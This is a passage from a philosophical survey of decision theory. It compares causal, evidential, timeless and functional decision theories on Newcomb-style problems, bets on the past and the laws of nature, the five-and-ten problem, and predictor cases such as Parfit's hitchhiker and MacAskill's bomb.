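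Gallow can therefore say that if Alice had chosen otherwise, the laws would have held, and that if she had chosen otherwise, the initial conditions would have been the same. He gives up Closure, which would let us combine these claims and infer that if she had chosen otherwise, she would have made her actual choice. On his account, the inference fails because no correct model can include her choice, the initial conditions and the occurrence of a miracle as separate variables, since the actual initial conditions and the absence of a miracle allow only one choice.

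He has independent reasons to require distinct variables. Suppose a die lands on five, which is both high and odd. A model that treated "high" and "odd" as separate variables could imply that if the die had not landed high, it would still have landed odd, which seems false. Impossible worlds also conflict with Closure, because in the closest world where Alice chooses otherwise, the past and L are the same but something they entail is false.

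Gallow tests his theory on bets with slightly different payoffs. Bet A pays $10 if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false, while Bet B pays $1 if it is true and $11 if it is false. The agent is certain that the proposition is true. If the proposition is that no miracle ever occurs, CDT with small miracles recommends B, because whichever bet she takes, a miracle would have occurred if she had taken the other. If the proposition specifies the exact initial conditions, CDT with a different past recommends B for a similar reason. On Gallow's theory, she should take A in both cases. He also keeps the usual advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the agent's choice does not influence the prediction.

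His theory gives no answer when the proposition says both that there are no miracles and that the initial conditions were as they were, because it can't settle whether that proposition would still have been true if she had chosen the other bet. Gallow doesn't think this makes the case a counterexample to CDT, because he finds it unclear what she should do. If she takes A and gets $10, he is tempted to say that this gained her $9 over B. But taking B would have required the past or the laws to be different, and then B would have paid $11, so he is also tempted to say that taking A lost her $1.

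He adds that a combination can be within a person's control even if neither part of it is. If you don't flip a coin, it lands neither heads nor tails. You couldn't have ensured that it landed heds or ensured that it landed tails, but you could have made it land one way or the other by flipping it. This is a good reason not to assume that the combined proposition is outside the agent's control. Still, she is certain that the proposition is true, so in every case she considers possible, A pays $10 and B pays $1. That makes it hard to believe that the choice is as unclear as Gallow suggests.

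Alice's original bets raise a different problem for Gallow. P covers every ancient state of the world that leads, under the actual laws, to her lowering her hand, which is how she takes Bet 2, rather than specifying one exact state. If the nearby worlds contain small miracles, her choice doesn't influence P, and CDT recommends Bet 1. If they have slightly different pasts, P is true in exactly those where she lowers her hand, so her choice influences P by Gallow's own standard, and CDT recommends Bet 2. Gallow argues that it makes no difference which nearby worlds we use. His argument works for exact initial conditions, but it seems to fail for P.

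### Letting the decision settle what stays fixed

McNamara lets the context of a decision determine which facts counterfactuals hold fixed, instead of looking for a single theory that keeps everything fixed. This is much like how a remark about Fred's wish to live changed what the onlookers held fixed when he stood on the roof. In a decision about whether L is true, Alice can hold L fixed and affirm it. To get the winning answer in Betting on the Past, she also has to hold the laws fixed and let the ancient state vary, because Bet 1 looks better if the ancient state stays the same.

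Such a view can escape Elga's proof, which assumes that agents with the same probabilities suppose their options in the same way. But it needs an independent account of which facts to hold fixed in each context. Otherwise, a defender could choose them after seeing which bet wins. Gallow's combined bet is a hard test for such an account because a single decision concerns both the past and the laws.

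Fusco defends CDT by treating the laws as a predictor. The laws, applied to the state of the world in 1900, infallibly predict whether the agent in Elga's problems will raise her hand. Fusco also appeals to the shift in an agent's credences once she has chosen, since her choice is evidence about the past and the laws. But this shift can't solve the problem on its own, because with small miracles, CDT gives the same advice about both bets whatever Alice's credence in P and however likely she is to affirm L. The defence also needs Fusco's claim that CDT doesn't have to use counterfactual suppositions in both of Elga's problems.

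Brian Hedden replaces causal dependence with counterfactual dependence. On his view, an agent should consider what would be the case if she took an option, whether or not the option would cause it. He therefore doesn't need to explain away how the past or the laws depend on her choice by pointing out that she doesn't cause them to be different. But his advice about Alice's bets still depends on whether Lewis or Dorr is right about counterfactuals.

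An example from Kment supports part of this view. You and Mary each have a button, and if either of you presses it today, a government department will make the world better tomorrow. Only the first press counts. You are certain that Mary will press hers shortly after 8 p.m., whatever you do. If you press yours earlier, you will cause the improvement, but the world will be just as good if you don't, so you have no reason to press it unless you care about who causes it. The rule in decision theory therefore shouldn't simply be to cause good outcomes.

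### Combining evidential and causal assessments

Kment doesn't think counterfactual dependence is the right replacement either, because of Ahmed's bets. He starts from the principle that an agent should hold fixed any fact she is certain is unaffected, meaning that it is neither part of her options nor a causal result of her decision. Unless causes can work backwards, the unaffected facts include the whole past and the laws of nature. Alice is certain that the past and the laws make P true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1, and she should hold this fixed when she evaluates each bet. Ordinary CDT gives weight to a world where she takes Bet 1 and P is true, which conflicts with this certainty.

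Kment supports his rule by imagining an adviser who has the agent's values and knows all the unaffected facts. The agent should try to value her options as this adviser would. If the unaffected facts rule out an option, the adviser can't give it a value without imagining that some of those facts are false. Kment concludes that the agent should evaluate each option assuming that it is compatible with the unaffected facts.

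In the cases he considers, this amounts to a weighted average of two familiar assessments:

U(A) = w · V₁(A) + (1 − w) · V₂(A)

V₁ is the value EDT gives the option, assuming that the unaffected facts determine whether the agent takes it. V₂ is the value CDT gives it, assuming that they don't. The weight w is the agent's credence that those facts determine whether she takes the option, given that they allow her to take it.

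In Betting on the Past, Alice is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, so w is 1 for both bets and the rule, like EDT, recommends Bet 2. In Betting on the Laws, the value of affirming L is her credence in L on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow her to affirm it. She should affirm L if neither that assumption nor the assumption that they allow her to deny it has any bearing on whether L is true.

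Under the revised rules, an agent facing Newcomb's problem should take both boxes if she is certain that the unaffected facts don't determine her choice. If she is certain that they do, she should take only one, even if she isn't certain that the predictor is right.

For an intermediate case, suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. The agent gives a credence of 0.5 to the unaffected facts determining her choice, and if they do, she thinks they are equally likely to determine either option. When she evaluates one-boxing, she sets aside the 25% of cases where they determine that she takes both. The remaining cases are the 25% where they determine that she takes one box and the 50% where they leave her choice open, so w is 1/3. The same is true of two-boxing. Suppose also that if her choice is open, the million is there with probability 0.5. The values are then:

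- One-boxing: 1/3 × $900,000 + 2/3 × $500,000 ≈ $633,000
- Two-boxing: 1/3 × $101,000 + 2/3 × $501,000 ≈ $368,000

One-boxing is better whenever w is more than 0.00125. In this example, w passes that threshold if her credence that the unaffected facts determine her choice is above only about 0.25%. Under Kment's rule, almost anyone who takes determinism seriously should therefore take one box.

Causal decision theorists will object that taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there. Kment answers that this kind of argument fails in Betting on the Past, where Bet 1 is also better whether or not P is true. He replaces it with a narrower principle, on which an agent may argue from dominance only if the states she considers don't depend counterfactually on her choice and are equally probable whichever option she assumes to be possible. In Newcomb's problem, the second condition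 holds if she is certain that her choice is undetermined, but it generally fails otherwise.

Another objection is that the advice changes too suddenly. Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent's credence that the million is there is 0.5. If she is certain that the unaffected facts give one of her options a chance of 99.99% but don't determine her choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that they do determine it, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that her credence that the million is there, given that an option is possible, changes just as abruptly. This explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump implausible can take it as a reason to doubt that so much should depend on whether an option is strictly possible.

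The rule also has to distinguish between facts that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. In a determined world, the laws together with yesterday's state entail the laws together with tomorrow's state, and vice versa, so the two combinations are true in the same worlds. Kment wants to say that a choice can't affect the first combination but may affect the second. He therefore can't define an unaffected fact by the set of possible worlds where it is true.

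He also accepts that the rule sometimes tells people to bet against a theory they believe. In his example, an agent sees three blackboards, and a random device has decided which one carries a true message:

| Message | Probability |
|---|---|
| L is true, and the past and L determine that she denies L | 0.6 |
| L is true, and the past and L determine that she affirms L | 0.1 |
| L is false, the laws are indeterministic, and she has a 1/7 chance of affirming L | 0.3 |

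She is 70% confident that L is true. But she can affirm L only if the second or third message is true, and on that assumption the probability that L is true is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. She can deny L only if the first or third message is true, and on that assumption the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. Under Kment's rule, she should therefore deny L.

He finds this plausible on reflection, but it is a major concession. Of the people who face these blackboards and affirm L, 70% are right, while only 30% of those who deny it are. Under EDT, she should therefore affirm L. A causal decision theorist may distrust such statistics in Newcomb's problem, but here they match her own confidence in L.

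Kment's objection to Selective Causal Decision Theory uses another bet on P. Someone tossed a coin yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. If Alice raises her hand, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She is certain of determinism, so P is false if she raises her hand and true if she lowers it. Raising it therefore wins only if the coin landed heads (40%), and lowering it wins only if the coin landed tails (60%), so she should lower it.

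Kment's formulation of the selective rule gives the opposite advice. Each option is compatible with both winning and losing, so Alice crosses out no outcomes. If p is her credence in P, raising her hand is worth 0.6p + 0.4 and lowering it is worth 0.6p. Crossing out hypotheses instead of outcomes doesn't help if the hypotheses state only what each option would lead to. When p is 0.5, raising her hand is then worth about 0.57 and lowering it about 0.43. This happens because one hypothesis, on which raising her hand would win and lowering it would lose, covers every case where the coin landed heads, including cases where P is true.

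Sandgren and Williamson could get the right values of 0.4 and 0.6 by dividing this hypothesis according to whether P is true. But they would then need a reason not to divide the hypotheses as finely in Newcomb's problem. If a determinist's hypotheses there included everything that determines her choice, she would evaluate each option by crossing out the cases that don't fit it. The selective rule would then imply, as Kment's does, that she should take one box.

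### Keeping evidential decision theory

Ahmed's own answer is to keep EDT, which already recommends Bet 2. Under EDT, Alice should also affirm L, as long as affirming it isn't strong evidence that it is false. Neither calculation uses a theory of counterfactuals, so someone using EDT doesn't have to decide whether the past or the laws would have been different.

In Ahmed's view, choosing in a determined world means selecting between whole histories. If the histories where Alice takes Bet 1 obey the same deterministic laws as those where she takes Bet 2, the two groups have different states at every earlier time, and no history with Bet 1 has a past that makes P true. Alice compares the two groups and finds that only the histories with Bet 2 make her richer. This avoids the impossible combinations that cause trouble for CDT, because each history contains a past that fits its choice.

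The main objection is that selecting a history in this sense may bring about nothing the agent wants. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT selects a history where she takes one box, because most of these histories contain the million. But taking one box doesn't put the million there, and it costs her $1,000. By the same reasoning, the dog-walker should switch on her lamp because that would be good news about the street lamp, although her switch has no effect on it.

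Kment presents an argument, which goes back to Nozick, that makes the objection more vivid. If the agent knew what was in the opaque box, she would take both boxes, whatever it contained. She knows this in advance, so it seems she should defer to her better-informed self and take both now. Under EDT, however, she should make a choice she knows she would reject if she could see inside the box.

Determinism weakens this argument. In Betting on the Past, a better-informed Alice who knew only whether P was true would prefer Bet 1 in either case, but taking it would lose her a dollar. If she also knew that P determines her choice, she would see that she can't both take Bet 1 and win. Someone who is certain that the past determines her choice of boxes can raise the same objection to an adviser who sees the money but ignores what determines her choice. She still has to decide whether to value her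 options as that adviser would or to assume, as Kment recommends, that each option fits the facts she can't affect. The lamp example is harder for Ahmed, because it doesn't require certainty about determinism, and few people would expect to light the street by using a switch indoors.

The table gives each rule's advice when Alice is certain of determinism in Betting on the Past, almost certain of L in Betting on the Laws, and faces a fallible predictor in Newcomb's problem.

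| Rule | Betting on the Past | Betting on the Laws | Newcomb's problem | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with small miracles | Bet 1 | May deny L | Both boxes | Recommends a certain loss |
| CDT with a slightly different past | Bet 2 | Affirm L | Both boxes | May bet against well-supported history |
| Selective CDT alone | Bet 2 | May deny L | Both boxes | Depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities |
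| Selective CDT with fixed laws | Bet 2 | Affirm L | Both boxes | Needs impossible worlds or a restricted reading of the bet |
| CDT with counterfactuals from causal models | Depends on which worlds count as nearby | Affirm L | Both boxes | Gives up Closure and is silent on some bets |
| Context-dependent CDT | Bet 2 if the context fixes the laws | Affirm L if the context fixes the laws | Both boxes if the context fixes the prediction | Needs an account of what each context fixes |
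| Weighted evidential and causal assessment | Bet 2 | Usually affirm L | One box, unless she is almost certain her choice is undetermined | Gives up dominance and can change its advice abruptly |
| EDT | Bet 2 | Affirm L, unless affirming it is strong evidence against it | One box | Recommends acts for the sake of good news |

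## The choice as the output of a computation

The rules in the table all treat a choice as one event at one place and time. Some philosophers and computer scientists instead identify the choice with the result of a computation, which several physical systems may carry out at different times. On this view, an agent's choice settles the result every time the computation is carried out, even if some of those times are in her past.

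### Twins in separate rooms

In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a deterministic program that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, puts the two programs in distant simulated rooms and gives them exactly the same inputs. Each can cooperate, by sending $1,000,000 to the other, or defect, by taking $1,000 for itself. No signal can pass between the rooms before both have chosen. The first program's payoffs are:

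| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The program cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The program defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under CDT, the program should defect, because it can't affect its copy and defecting always gets it $1,000 more. But both rooms contain the same program with the same inputs, so the copy will cooperate if and only if the original does. Two of the four outcomes are therefore impossible, as in Betting on the Past. Carlsmith concludes that the program is really choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and should cooperate.

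Carlsmith adds a whiteboard to each room. If the program wants a sentence to appear on its copy's board, it only has to write that sentence on its own board. If someone offered it $10 million to make the boards differ, it would fail whatever it tried. He describes this as control without causation and finds it extremely weird.

He also objects to the numbers CDT uses. Suppose the program is 99% confident that its copy will defect. CDT then values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But a program that cooperates will receive $1,000,000, so $10,000 is the wrong amount to expect. A causal decision theorist can answer that these figures are for comparing options, not forecasting winnings, and that the $1,000 difference is correct whatever the copy does. She can't as easily use the standard defence of two-boxing, that the predictor rewards irrational people, because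 this case has no predictor.

### Two calculators

The twins have a common cause, since someone made one from the other. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that a common cause in the past doesn't fully explain such correlations. He imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor and know that both work, but you haven't done the multiplication. You hear from a reliable source that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each number a probability of 0.5.

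An ordinary causal model treats the two calculators' screens as independent once their complete states are known. It therefore gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both show 669,186, and 0.5 that they show different numbers. But you are sure that the screens will match, so the probabilities should be 0.5 that both show 669,186 and 0 that they differ. If the devices rolled dice instead, knowing their complete states would remove the connection between the screens. The connection remains here because you are uncertain about arithmetic, and inspecting the hardware doesn't resolve that uncertainty unless you also do the calculation.

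Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each screen. Nobody observes this variable directly, but anyone can infer its value from a working calculator. In his account, the variable represents our uncertainty about the consequences of what we already believe. This uncertainty behaves in a graph much like uncertainty about a cause, though he denies that the number itself acts on the screens.

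### Timeless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT) applies the same method to choices. The agent represents her choice as the unknown output of a computation. She draws an arrow from that output to every event that carries out the computation, then intervenes on the output instead of on her physical act.

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. Soon after 7:00, the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings and lets the copy go through the whole experiment. It then puts the million in the opaque box if and only if the copy took that box alone. Andy himself chooses at 8:00. The graph has these arrows:

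- Andy at 7:00 → Simulation, and Andy at 7:00 → Act
- Output → Simulation, and Output → Act
- Simulation → Opaque box
- Opaque box → Money, and Act → Money

Andy and the simulation carry out the same computation because of Andy's state at 7:00, and Output is the result of that computation. Under do(Output = one box), the simulation takes one box, so the predictor puts the million in the opaque box, and Andy takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Under do(Output = both boxes), the simulation takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and Andy takes both boxes and gets $1,000. He should therefore take one box.

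CDT intervenes on Act instead, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so it recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky objects that this method compares cases in which the same computation gives different results in two places, which Andy knows can't happen.

TDT keeps the causal decision theorist's principle that only what lies downstream of a choice varies with it, but it places the choice at a different node in the graph. In the ordinary graph, the choice is the act, and the prediction isn't downstream of it. In the new graph, Andy identifies his choice with Output, which is upstream of both his act and the prediction. The prediction therefore depends on his choice, even though the predictor made the prediction before Andy acted. No arrow runs from a later event to an earlier one, because Output, like the product of 678 and 987, isn't an event with a date.

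Spohn's graph for one-boxing also places the decision upstream of both the act and the prediction. But his decision is a state of the person's mind, so it has to exist before the predictor studies her, which was the weak point of his argument. TDT doesn't require this earlier decision, but it does require some arrows to start from something other than an event.

TDT also differs from EDT. The dog-walker's decision is good evidence that the street lamp is lit, but the street lamp's sensor responds to darkness and doesn't compute what she will decide. Because there is no arrow from her output to the street lamp, TDT, like CDT, recommends leaving her own lamp off. Yudkowsky suggests that the two kinds of case differ in whether the agent has reason to commit in advance. A causal decision theorist would commit to one-boxing before the predictor studied her, because that would cause the predictor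 to put the million in the box. The dog-walker has no such reason to commit to switching on her lamp, because that wouldn't light the street lamp.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments concerns Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games and can reliably infer what is in the box from what other players choose. When his own turn comes, he uses a graph in which his choice has no connection with the prediction. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should treat himself as an exception. Bob can answer with Pearl's distinction between acts and actions, since as a player he wants to know what each choice would cause, not what it indicates.

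### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, restate the idea in a more general form. In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Her decision function takes her beliefs and observations and returns an act. If V is the value of the outcome, x is what she has observed and F(x) is the function's output given x, the two theories maximize these expectations:

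- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), x)
- FDT: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, FDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an event depends subjunctively on the function's output if it varies with that output. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a clerk writes down what a calculator displays, his note depends causally on the calculation, through the display. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe can depend on the same sum with no causal contact. If both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other causally or subjunctively.

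The formulas also differ in how they treat x, the agent's observation. Under CDT, the agent discards the cases where she would have observed something else. Under FDT, she uses x to identify which output to intervene on, but still counts those cases.

A blackmail example shows the effect. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage. An honest, infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

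Under EDT she should pay, because her paying would prove there are no termites. To apply FDT, let t be the probability of termites before any letter comes. If her function outputs "pay" when she receives a letter, she loses $1,000,000 with probability t and $1,000 with probability 1 − t, since letters then come only when there are no termites. If it outputs "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 with probability t and nothing otherwise. Refusing saves her an expected $1,000 × (1 − t), so FDT recommends it. CDT also recommends refusing, for the simpler reason that paying has no effect on termites.

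FDT gives a different answer from CDT and EDT in a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. His predictions are 99% accurate. Being left behind is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safe in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, so the driver usually leaves followers of either theory behind. Under FDT, an output of paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and an output of refusing has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so she should pay.

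*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and she uses logical instead of physical causal arrows. In Newcomb's problem, the first change is enough to recommend one-boxing, because her rule physically influences the prediction. The twins' case also requires the second change, because neither twin's rule physically influences the other.

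### Which part of a person is in the past

Carlsmith extends the twin case to the past. Suppose someone copied the program on Monday and it chooses on Friday. Its state on Monday and its code already fix what it will do. If it cooperates on Friday, it was always true that Monday's state would lead to cooperation, and anyone can confirm this by running Monday's untouched copy. Carlsmith thinks the program decides which answer was there all along, much as the person who raises a hand in Drescher's example decides whether an ancient state had P. He doesn't think the program changes the past, since the copy never held one answer and then another.

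Nate Soares replied that much of the apparent magic comes from using "you" for a single physical body. If two systems are exact copies with the same experiences, he sees no further fact about which of them is you. In his view, you are in both places, so it is no surprise that both bodies move when you act.

Exact copies of people don't exist, so Soares also distinguishes a whole person from the part of her that makes a given decision. A predictor might be unable to work out what she would draw on a whiteboard but easily work out whether she would take one box. In Soares's view, that predictor contains the short piece of reasoning by which she compares the options, but not her memories or the feeling of the wind on her face.

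He gives the example of playing a stag hunt against Carlsmith. In this game, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can safely hunt a hare alone. If both do the same simple calculation, they will make the same move. The calculation determines both moves, so neither player controls the other. If they could also win a prize by drawing identical pictures, they would probably fail, since a drawing depends on far more about a person than the calculation does.

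Soares therefore denies that he, with all his memories, controls the past. His decision procedure controls what comes after each point where something carries it out, and some of those points are earlier than others. It controls nothing before the first of them. Nothing was carrying out Drescher's deliberations a billion years ago, so on Soares's account they did not control how particles were arranged then.

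Carlsmith answered that the case would still feel magical to him because he identifies with his whole self, and he thought they might soon be arguing only about how to talk. But the distinction has practical consequences. Soares grants that much more of a person influences her choice when she is still wavering over Newcomb's problem and reacting to arguments she has just heard. A predictor would have to reproduce more of her to predict her choice correctly, and fewer other systems will share her computation.

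### If a fixed function had a different output

The most serious difficulty for TDT and FDT is that a function's output for a given input couldn't have been different. If F(x) is in fact one-boxing, supposing that it is two-boxing is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337. Both suppositions are contradictory, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that the opaque box is full and that it is empty.

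Yudkowsky accepts that a deliberating agent considers impossible cases. Only one of the outputs she imagines is possible, but she doesn't yet know which. He thinks this is better than considering a case she can already see is inconsistent, such as one where two working copies of a program give different outputs. That is a reason to vary both twins together, but it doesn't determine what else she should vary.

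Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any logical sentence and returns what would be the case if it were true, but they don't know how to define one. They therefore assume that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on what. They write that working out such graphs from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that finding every exact copy of the agent's algorithm wouldn't be enough, because the graph must also represent how that algorithm is connected to all others. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* likewise concludes that FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality.

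Alice's bet on P shows that FDT doesn't settle what she should hold fixed when she evaluates an output. Suppose she sets her output to raising her hand, which is how she takes Bet 1. She could keep the ancient state and the laws as they are and let what they entail vary. Then, if P means that the ancient state leads to her lowering her hand, her output determines whether P is true, and she should take Bet 2. If P instead lists the exact states that lead to her lowering it, her output makes no difference to P, and she should take Bet 1, which loses her a dollar. If she keeps the entailments and lets the ancient state vary, she should take Bet 2 on either wording of P.

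Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that matematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that an agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction of her would change. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who follows FDT can be almost certain that she will take one box and still has to evaluate taking two. Reasoning under uncertainty is therefore at best a partial model of her reasoning.

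### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can't use the conditionals of ordinary logic to compare its options. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so every conditional about an option the agent won't take is true. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can make an agent get an easy decision wrong.

An agent can take either $5 or $10. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it receives, so that U = A. The agent knows its own code and the rules of the problem. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form:

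(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. This design looks sensible because the agent gives up the $10 only if it has proved that taking $5 pays more.

Now let S be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)", and consider this argument:

1. Suppose that the agent finds a proof of S. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes $5.
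2. It then receives $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if the agent finds a proof of S, S is true.

The agent's proof system can carry out this argument itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. A version of the theorem applies to proof searches of limited length if the limit is high enough, so the agent finds a proof of S and takes $5.

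The agent makes no logical error. S is true because the agent doesn't take $10, and the agent doesn't take $10 because it has proved S. Its mistake is to treat a conditional that is true for this reason as information about what would happen if it took $10.

EDT has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Spohn's early observation that an evidential agent who assigns extreme probabilities to her own acts can end up doing anything. If she is certain that she won't take the better option, she can't condition on taking it, so she never finds out that it is better. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof about the agent's own output causes the same failure.

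One repair is to add a rule that if the agent proves it won't take an option, it immediately takes that option. Like Ismael's contrary switch, such an agent falsifies any such prediction it reaches. The rule also blocks the argument above. A proof of S no longer implies within the system that the agent takes $5, because the system can't prove that the new rule won't make it take $10. But the rule only prevents misleading proofs and doesn't explain what makes an answer about the untaken option correct.

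The intervention do(A = 10) gives the right answer. It deletes the equation for A and keeps U = A, so U = 10. But this requires someone to have already separated the equation for the agent from the equation for its surroundings. The agent in the example has only code and proofs, from which both U = A and A = 5 follow.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject another way to avoid impossible suppositions, which is to suppose that the agent uses a different function. The predictor studied the function she actually has, so she would also have to imagine that it had predicted her as if she had the other one, which brings back the original problem. Sjölander's 2026 framework doesn't need such suppositions, because its policy-maker changes people's decision theory before the predictor studies them, so the change affects the prediction through ordinary causal arrows. But when a twin chooses after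 the copying, no causal arrow runs from her own theory to her copy's.

### When two processes carry out the same computation

FDT also requires a standard for when two systems compute the same function. One device might multiply 678 by 987, while another adds up 987 copies of 678. Yudkowsky would let the two share one variable, since they provably give the same answer. He mentions the story of the young Gauss, who knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one at a time. A predictor may likewise reach Andy's answer in fewer steps, leaving out details such as the colour of the walls if they don't affect his reasoning.

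Real predictors are seldom provably right, so for them Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc and that such graphs aren't well suited to uncertainty about related pieces of mathematics.

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that gives the same results as ours, except that it puts a minus sign only on the results ours leave unsigned. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what its users take the sign to mean, which its circuits alone don't determine. If so, how people interpret a predictor's symbols could also affect whether its prediction depends on someone's choice. Defenders of FDT can reply that only the match between the agent's act and the prediction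 matters, however anyone labels them. But FDT is meant to ignore merely statistical matches, so a match alone isn't enough.

Suppose a stranger makes the same choice as you in 70% of prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs above. One explanation is that in 40% of cases she carries out your computation, and in the rest she matches you half the time by chance, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Cooperating then raises the probability that she cooperates by 0.4, which is worth $400,000 to you and costs $1,000. Another explanation is that a similar upbringing inclines you both the same way, though you reason differently. Cooperating then gains you nothing from her and still costs $1,000. The frequencies are the same, but FDT recommends cooperating under the first explanation and defecting under the second, so a defender of FDT has to know why the correlation holds. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic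 to EDT, thinks a strong correlation should count even when the copies are imperfect, for instance if one twin gets a blue hat and the other a red one.

### Disputes over the recommendations

Other critics object to what FDT tells people to do. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the function's output were "don't have children", the man would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz finds this absurd, because the man already exists and his choice can't change that.

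In MacAskill's best-known case, a person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill her if she takes that box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because it expected her to take the right box. If it had expected her to take the left box, it would have put no bomb there. She can see the bomb, but FDT still recommends the left box. If the function's output is to take the left box, she dies only if the predictor erred, which it does once in 10²⁴ cases. Avoiding a certain payment of $100 is then worth the risk unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶.

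MacAskill makes the same complaint about the traveller who has reached the city. He says that by paying, she gives up a guaranteed $1,000. Soares answers that she gives up nothing. If the driver read her correctly, a traveller who wouldn't pay is not in the city, so imagining herself there with the money is as mistaken as imagining that her twin cooperates while she defects. Soares grants that an opponent may reply that this is not what would happen if she kept the money.

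He supports his answer by dividing such problems into cases where the predictor is accurate and cases where it isn't. Everyone agrees on keeping the money in the second kind. He argues that the dispute must therefore be about the first, where keeping it contradicts the description of the case. But a causal decision theorist doesn't have to accept this division. She thinks that whether the driver was right depends on what the traveller does now, so she doesn't hold his accuracy fixed when comparing the traveller's options. Sandgren and Williamson gave a similar reply when Ahmed divided problems with fallible predictors in this way.

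Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to results. People who follow FDT are rescued and find the million more often, so anyone would be glad to hear that her daughter followed it. They restrict the claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem and the agent has accurate beliefs about it. They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, a game could punish everyone who acts as a particular follower of FDT does. The outcome would depend only on behaviour, but that follower would always lose.

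Sjölander directs his complaint about undefined standards partly at a 2020 paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares. *Functional Decision Theory* does name a measure, the average utility of agents who face a problem repeatedly. By that measure, taking the left box is the better policy in MacAskill's example, since nearly everyone who follows it finds the box empty. But MacAskill asks what someone should do after she has looked and seen the bomb. We can answer that question with an average over people who mostly saw an empty box only if she ought to choose as she would have wanted to before she looked.

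CDT also makes embarrassing recommendations. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a woman must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict her perfectly, will be waiting in whichever city she chooses. She could pay $1 for a truly random coin, which Death can't predict and which would give her a 50% chance of survival. Let q be her probability that she will stay in Damascus, and so also that Death will be there. Under CDT, her chance of survival seems to be q if she flees and 1 − q if she stays. One of these is at least 50%, so CDT recommends not buying the coin, although she is certain that she will die without it. FDT recommends buying it because it treats Death's location as dependent on her choice.
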